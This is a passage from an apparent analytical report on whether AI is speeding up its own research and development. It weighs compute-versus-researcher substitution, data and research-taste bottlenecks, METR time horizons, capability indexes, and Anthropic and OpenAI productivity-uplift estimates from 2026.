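| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

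If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a job in which half the work can't be sped up.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies responded by greatly increasing their compute per researcher. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

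But a company that builds larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model each company could run. Computing became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment still rose faster than salaries. On this measure, σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing.

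The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, a software explosion depends on whether r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find the latter condition implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. When they changed how they priced compute, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line, though they describe this result as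 qualitatively similar.

Work published in 2026 has clarified the disagreement without settling it. Chan and colleagues think it depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. Better algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, so a company can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before.

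Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might find ways to predict more. But some of the best ideas show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small gains with little. A company that tested such an idea only on small models could easily discard it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiments out of its model, so its 49% chance of an explosion applies only if experiments are not what limits progress.

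Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

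This is good evidence that capabilities can rise faster than training runs grow. It is much weaker evidence that researchers can make progress without more compute for experiments, because Anthropic's researchers had a growing supply of chips to use in finding those better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A shortage of chips for experiments should show in how a company spends its money and computing time. The company would value extra chips much more than extra AI researchers, and its progress would speed up and slow down with chip deliveries. OpenAI, however, increased the share of its research computing that goes to coding AI a hundredfold, which suggests that in early 2026 it still gained more from extra AI labour than from the experiments those chips could have run, though the share may have started close to zero.

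Cunningham and colleagues propose an easy test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would achieve a lot, compute is the limit. An even better test would be to watch a company whose chip supply had stopped growing. If its AI progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence that the compute argument is wrong.

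### Data that AI can't make for itself

Much of AI's training data has come from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But AI can make its own training data where a program can check the answers. For example, a model writes many mathematics problems and attempts them, a program discards the wrong answers, and the next model trains on the rest. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Companies also build simulated environments in which an AI can practise a task millions of times and have its attempts scored.

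Some AI research suits this method very well. If an AI changes code to make it run faster, a timer shows within minutes whether it succeeded. A two-year research plan is much harder to score, because the result arrives two years later and depends on many things besides the plan.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the dispute over how much this matters. Davidson expects automated researchers to find learning methods that need far less data. Human learning shows that such methods are possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's driverless cars needed. An AI that could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery would probably have mastered learning in general and might need only a little human data for each new field.

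Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, replies that even an excellent learner can't learn from data that don't exist. Much of the skill of designing experiments or running a huge computing cluster exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would probably fail. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

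The teenager example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long automated researchers would take to discover it. Reed's argument seems stronger for chip factories than for AI research, because AI companies have detailed records of their own work and employ the experts who did it. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to delay the later step to TED-AI, which also needs expertise in other fields, than to prevent a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

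Human expertise is already scarce in some of this work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told the publication Transformer that building environments to teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions requires experts in attacking AI systems, and that a limited number of them are available to hire.

If data became the limit, scores in mathematics and coding would keep climbing because a program can easily check the answers, while skills such as managing a long project would improve only after someone had collected examples of them. Spending on human experts would also start to catch up with spending on chips. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute. Rapid improvement in a field where nobody had gathered much data would instead support Davidson's view.

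### Research taste

Research taste, the ability to choose which ideas to try, could remain a limit even if AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and had plenty of data. It also affects how much progress a fixed stock of chips allows. If better choices raise the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, the same chips produce twice as many improvements.

Anthropic tested one part of this skill using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It then gave Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.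 Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than they did. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these results would beat the researcher about 42% of the time, but Anthropic hasn't published how common each kind is.

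The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the human choices stayed the same while the models changed. With so few moments, chance could easily move the difference by about six points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already chosen. Choosing the investigation may be a much harder skill.

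Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had said that a demonstration of autonomous research would change their minds, and Anthropic published one in April 2026. The company gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's performance alone (0%) to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

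However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. This fits Lambert's view that AI will excel at improving a single score long before it can match the best researchers at making many ideas work together in one model without making anything else worse. Two of the interviewed researchers likewise thought that having ideas is easy but recognising the good ones is hard. Another pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model tends to learn what is typical in its data.

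Anthropic replies that AI may lack taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step results give this some support. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed up research enormously without ever having good taste. It goes further and says its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if AI never acquires good taste.

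Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and stays with people, research can go up to 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but as research approaches that speed, further improvements in AI add almost nothing. For the acceleration to continue, the human part has to keep shrinking, which requires AI to develop the taste to choose directions.

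If research taste were the bottleneck, agents would run many more experiments without a matching increase in discoveries that reach the next frontier model, and people would still supply the ideas behind each major advance. Models could get better at cases where researchers had chosen badly without ruling this out. Their win rate against strong human moves would be more informative. It is 20%, and we would expect it to climb towards 50% if the models' judgement were becoming as good as the researchers' in those cases.

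## Testing whether AI capabilities are improving faster

If AI is already speeding up its own development, and none of these limits has cancelled the effect, capabilities should be improving faster than they used to. Forecasters need to check whether the pace has changed before asking whether AI changed it. Otherwise they may try to explain a speed-up that was only noise, or credit AI with one that had another cause.

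Whether AI capabilities are improving faster depends on the units. Suppose the longest task AI can complete doubles every six months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. Each gain is larger than the last in hours, but the pace of doubling is constant. Most forecasters count doublings, so they say progress is accelerating only when the doubling time shrinks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so none can show how big a leap was. This objection is sound for any single measure, but it is weaker when several measures built in different ways speed up at about the same time.

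### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks in software and research engineering. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

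A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

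METR's first results showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019, with signs that it had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These faults matter more for the length of the horizon than for its growth. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for example if METR overestimated the times for long tasks more than for short ones. That is possible, because METR has fewer long tasks and they are harder to time.

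The choice of tasks affects the measured pace. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the AI models being compared had not improved. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or nearly six weeks of progress if time horizons double every four months.

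By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, it needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so it is far too wide to show whether progress sped up over two months.

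Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In May METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the tasks were inadequate only for measuring the horizon at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. The 80% horizon was indeed still measurable, so forecasters had good reason to use it to check whether Mythos Preview broke the trend.

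In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of which it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers only public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is close to the pace METR had measured since 2024, so on this measure public models were still on the faster trend in late 2026, with no clear sign of a second acceleration.

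METR is also trying a measure that doesn't require ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, and only the two newest models made real improvements. One project and six models are too few to show a change of pace, though a series of such results could eventually do so.

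### One score from many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks run out too, often within months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in which a model's predicted score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, not the elasticity of substitution. The slope α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

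If α is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units above scores 98%. The first unit of progress added 38 percentage points and the second only 10, so anyone watching this benchmark alone would think AI progress had slowed. A harder benchmark would still show the full second unit of progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. The capability estimates also track METR's time horizon well. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation, so when the index rises steadily, the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals.

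The group then tested whether such an index could detect an acceleration. In simulations where the pace of progress suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations where the pace stayed the same, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely after a doubling as after no change. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look, but it would be too weak as evidence to establish that progress had accelerated.

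On the real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024, after which the leading models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. The speed-up was just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm, but it matched the one in METR's time horizons at about the same date.

### The speed-up of 2024

A curve with more bends will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and scoring their predictions for the following six months. It then added the next result and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line, meaning a constant pace, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

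Epoch AI applied this test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as older models.

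The fourth index, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected.

The speed-up from 2024 is well supported in mathematics and coding, where several measures agree and the test used data that had not been used to fit the curves. Its cause is less certain. At about the same time as companies introduced reasoning models, they began using more computing to answer questions and more training by trial and error. Ho and colleagues also place the break some months before the first reasoning models, though their method can't date it precisely. AI gave researchers little help at the time, so an acceleration does not necessarily mark the start of a feedback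 loop.

The study doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Two straight lines describe a single change to a faster but constant pace. Several of the other curves bend upwards indefinitely, and on individual metrics some of them predicted about as well as the two lines.

### How one model changes the slope

An acceleration that has only just begun is much harder to detect. Suppose a company's first model scores 120 on an index, and later models score 128 after six months, 135 after 12, 139 after 16, 145 after 20 and 153 after 22. To test whether progress has sped up, an analyst picks a break date and compares the slopes before and after it, drawing each line from the first model in that period to the last. The final column shows the results if the company releases one more model in month 24 that scores 150.

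| Break at month | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Ratio with the extra model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 14.3 | 28.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 48.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The same six scores show a modest acceleration or a more than threefold one, depending on the break date. The latest date gives the largest ratio because the eight-point jump is then averaged over only two months. Adding one ordinary model removes most or all of the effect. But an analyst who counts only record-breaking models would leave that model out, because its score of 150 is below the record of 153, and would still report a ratio of 3.2. If the extra model had scored 161 instead, the ratio for the latest break would also have stayed at 3.2, but with better evidence behind it.

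### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced almost exactly this problem in April 2026. It keeps an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, which combines public benchmarks with many of Anthropic's own. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and that Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining nearly 16 points a year, so the eight-point gain was about six months of progress at that rate.

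*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the ratios of slopes that Anthropic published for three break dates: 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, 1.86 at Opus 4.5 and 2.00 at Sonnet 4.5. The highest ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, whose score was less certain than those of earlier models because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

Anthropic agreed that the slope had risen but said it didn't know whether the rise would continue. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic withheld the details as "research-sensitive", though it showed more to external reviewers, so the public had to take this explanation largely on trust.

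In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the jump: (1) a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals; (2) a burst of training compute; (3) new general skills that make long tasks much easier; and (4) AI making Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd thought the first two most plausible and judged that AI's help to researchers was too small to explain the jump.

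When one company is catching up, its progress can make the whole field seem to be accelerating. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and when Naam converted its scores to the public scale, Mythos Preview was close to the industry's trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that this conversion uses Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't an independent measurement. The conversion does show that a model can be well above its maker's trend while staying near the industry's.

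Revenue can be misleading in a similar way. Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up. If one company always grows 3.5-fold a year and another, which starts with a tenth of the total revenue, always grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold to 6.6-fold over three years. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep up its growth once it was no longer taking market share from OpenAI.

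A one-time increase in training compute could also have produced a jump of about the size observed. Mythos Preview cost roughly five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how capability rises with compute implies a gain worth about six months of normal progress at the frontier. However, that estimate comes from only three families of models, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute it used. A company also can't repeat such an increase every two months. AP reports that METR later ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's faster progress over the year as a whole, which makes compute a less convincing explanation for anything beyond the single jump.

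Todd named two tests of whether AI capabilities were accelerating. The first was whether Mythos Preview would reach an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which he considered six months of progress in two months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a figure of about four hours, so the model fell short. The second was whether the next major releases would also be above trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend. This was weaker evidence against a lasting acceleration than it looked, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model and came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help. In spring 2026, the public evidence fitted a single jump at least as well as a lasting acceleration.

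### Messy work and hidden models

Most of these measures use tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Companies can train on such tasks very efficiently, so scores may start rising faster while other abilities improve at the old pace. METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single round of tests, so METR would have to repeat them on later models to find out whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

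By November, Naam put the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and on OpenAI's own research tasks at 33-fold. That is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. A constant gap would delay milestones without changing the rate of progress. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean AI is improving more slowly at real research than at benchmarks.

Release dates can also distort the apparent pace of progress. If a company finishes two models six months apart, holds the first back for four months and releases the second at once, the public sees six months of progress in two. Delaying only the second model would make progress look slower than it was, and a company that keeps its best models to itself can speed up without outsiders noticing.

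Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but points out that this explanation no longer fits once unreleased models are included. With those models, METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the scores well. On that reading, Anthropic did speed up, but part of the apparent acceleration was a single jump.

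## From faster individual work to faster research

If AI caused part of Anthropic's speed-up, its help with individual tasks must have carried through to the company's research as a whole. AI has to write code, some of that code has to finish useful tasks, and those tasks have to raise each person's output enough to speed up research. Much of the gain is lost between these steps. In spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, and its researchers estimated their uplift (how much more they got done with AI than without it) at about fourfold. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company still didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

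### From code to finished tasks

Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase until February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80%. Amdahl's law limits how much time that can save. Someone who spends 30% of the week writing code would finish the week's work only about 1.4 times as fast if AI wrote all that code instantly. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

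Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer work on that problem for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of work.

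Finished tasks are a better guide than lines of code. OpenAI published two reports on them in 2026, both titled *Research acceleration*. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. In the November report, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

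Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the overall improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing this kind of code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers then raised the share of monitoring to three-quarters, the rate would rise to about 66% even if the agents hadn't improved.

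These rates cover only unaided work. In September OpenAI found that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction can still save someone most of a day, so the unaided rate leaves out much of the benefit. It also leaves out the effort of correcting mistakes in work that looks finished, which can be considerable, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

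### How much of the work AI leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced Anthropic's automation index, which tries to measure AI's part in all of the company's AI research and development, including work that involves no code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated AI's role on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the scale's main levels.

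| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of the work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | None at AL0, rising to assistance | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |

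The share of work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to a quarter within a few months. Part of this very fast rise may come from how the scale works. If many kinds of task were just below the line between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved that much work across it. The result also depends heavily on where the raters draw that line, because about two-thirds of the work is rated AL3. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

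The index's percentages are compatible with very different speed-ups because they don't measure speed. Suppose they were shares of the time the work would take without AI, and that AI made the work it leads ten times faster and left the bottom 10% unchanged. If collaboration doubled the speed of everything else, the work as a whole would go 2.2 times faster. If collaboration added only 20% to that speed, the whole would go 1.5 times faster. Most of the difference comes from work that people still direct closely, which isn't included in the headline figure of 26%.

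### What people get done

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams to estimate AI's overall effect on their work. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. Polls in October gave a figure of twelve times.

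METR had already shown, in a randomised trial in 2025, that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. It collected 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers planned to do on their own projects, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes therefore took 119 with AI, while the developer thought it had taken about 80. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed by the same proportion, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. The proportion could easily be different for other people with much better tools, but METR thought the problem serious enough to raise in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

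The slowdown itself is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models appeared to speed developers up noticeably, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. If the tasks that AI helps with most are missing, the measured benefit will be too small. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three tasks at the same time may finish them all in two hours, but a study that times each task separately records two hours for each, or six in total. METR's original trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but poor evidence of how large the speedup is now.

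OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that leaves less room for exaggeration. There were 101 respondents, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which implies that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, an uplift of about 1.7. That uplift estimate could be too high if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues, or too low if they disliked the idea of giving up colleagues at all.

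Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a smaller OpenAI poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Giving every researcher such an engineer would double the team, so this suggests an uplift somewhat above 1.7, though an engineer's help may be worth less than another researcher's. The poll sets no upper limit on the uplift, but the headcount answer suggests that fourfold is too high, especially as OpenAI's staff gave that answer months after Anthropic's poll, when they had better agents.

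The agents' running time suggests a much larger change. In October, they ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But extra running time takes very little effort from a researcher, and some of it goes into attempts that fail or nobody uses.

### From uplift to the progress multiplier

Even an accurate uplift figure has to be converted into a progress multiplier, and the conversion depends on what the figure means. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out several meanings. A fourfold uplift might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This measure overstates AI's value if people chose some of the work because AI made it easy. The figure might instead mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, or as having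 the same staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Speeding up staff is worth more than adding staff, because extra staff duplicate some of each other's work.

Redwood's calculation assumes that staff do everything four times as fast. It takes the pace of algorithmic research to be proportional to

L^0.55 · C^0.45

Here L is the speed at which staff work and C is the compute they have for experiments. If both quadruple, research goes four times as fast. If only L quadruples, research goes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips at 1, well within the wide range that Whitfill and Wu's estimates allow.

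Faster staff don't make training runs grow any faster, and Redwood attributes about a third of AI progress to that growth. The remaining two-thirds comes from algorithms, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75

This is the pace at a single moment, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Redwood is also unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table shows the effect of these choices for three levels of uplift: Redwood's own guess for Anthropic in April 2026, the poll result reduced by the error in METR's trial, and the poll result itself.

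| Uplift | Progress multiplier with a labour exponent of 0.3 | With 0.55 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were doing everything four times as fast, and added that its author's timelines would shorten radically if evidence showed they were. Redwood guessed the speedup was 1.55 times, which would make AI progress only about 20% faster.

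Redwood's assumption that larger training runs contribute a third of progress now looks too cautious, at least for Anthropic. In December, Kaplan described algorithms as the main source of recent progress, which suggests that larger training runs contributed less than that. If algorithms supplied 90% of recent progress, a true fourfold uplift would roughly double the pace of progress.

Anthropic's own estimate implied a much smaller effect. When it announced Mythos Preview, the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about fortyfold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Redwood's formula requires an uplift of 5.3, and Redwood says the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8. A fortyfold uplift would be necessary only if the labour exponent were about 0.25, which is below the range Redwood finds plausible. More likely,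 Anthropic didn't take its poll to mean that staff were doing everything four times as fast.

We can also apply the formula to OpenAI, whose staff said in a separate question that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents. Losing that much compute would slow algorithmic research by about 15%, which implies that the agents speed it up by about 17%. The headcount answer implies a speedup of at most 32%. With Redwood's allowance for training compute, overall AI progress would be 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as without the agents.

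OpenAI's benchmark results are consistent with an effect of this size. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's index since late 2024. But the two indexes combine different benchmarks, which could explain the whole difference.

Individual uplift doesn't fully translate into overall progress, partly because agents do very little of some kinds of work. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributed every core idea they identified to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety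 monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

The effect of AI agents is hard to separate from the effect of having more chips. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its figures for code, experiments and finished tasks.

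### Task lengths at work and on benchmarks

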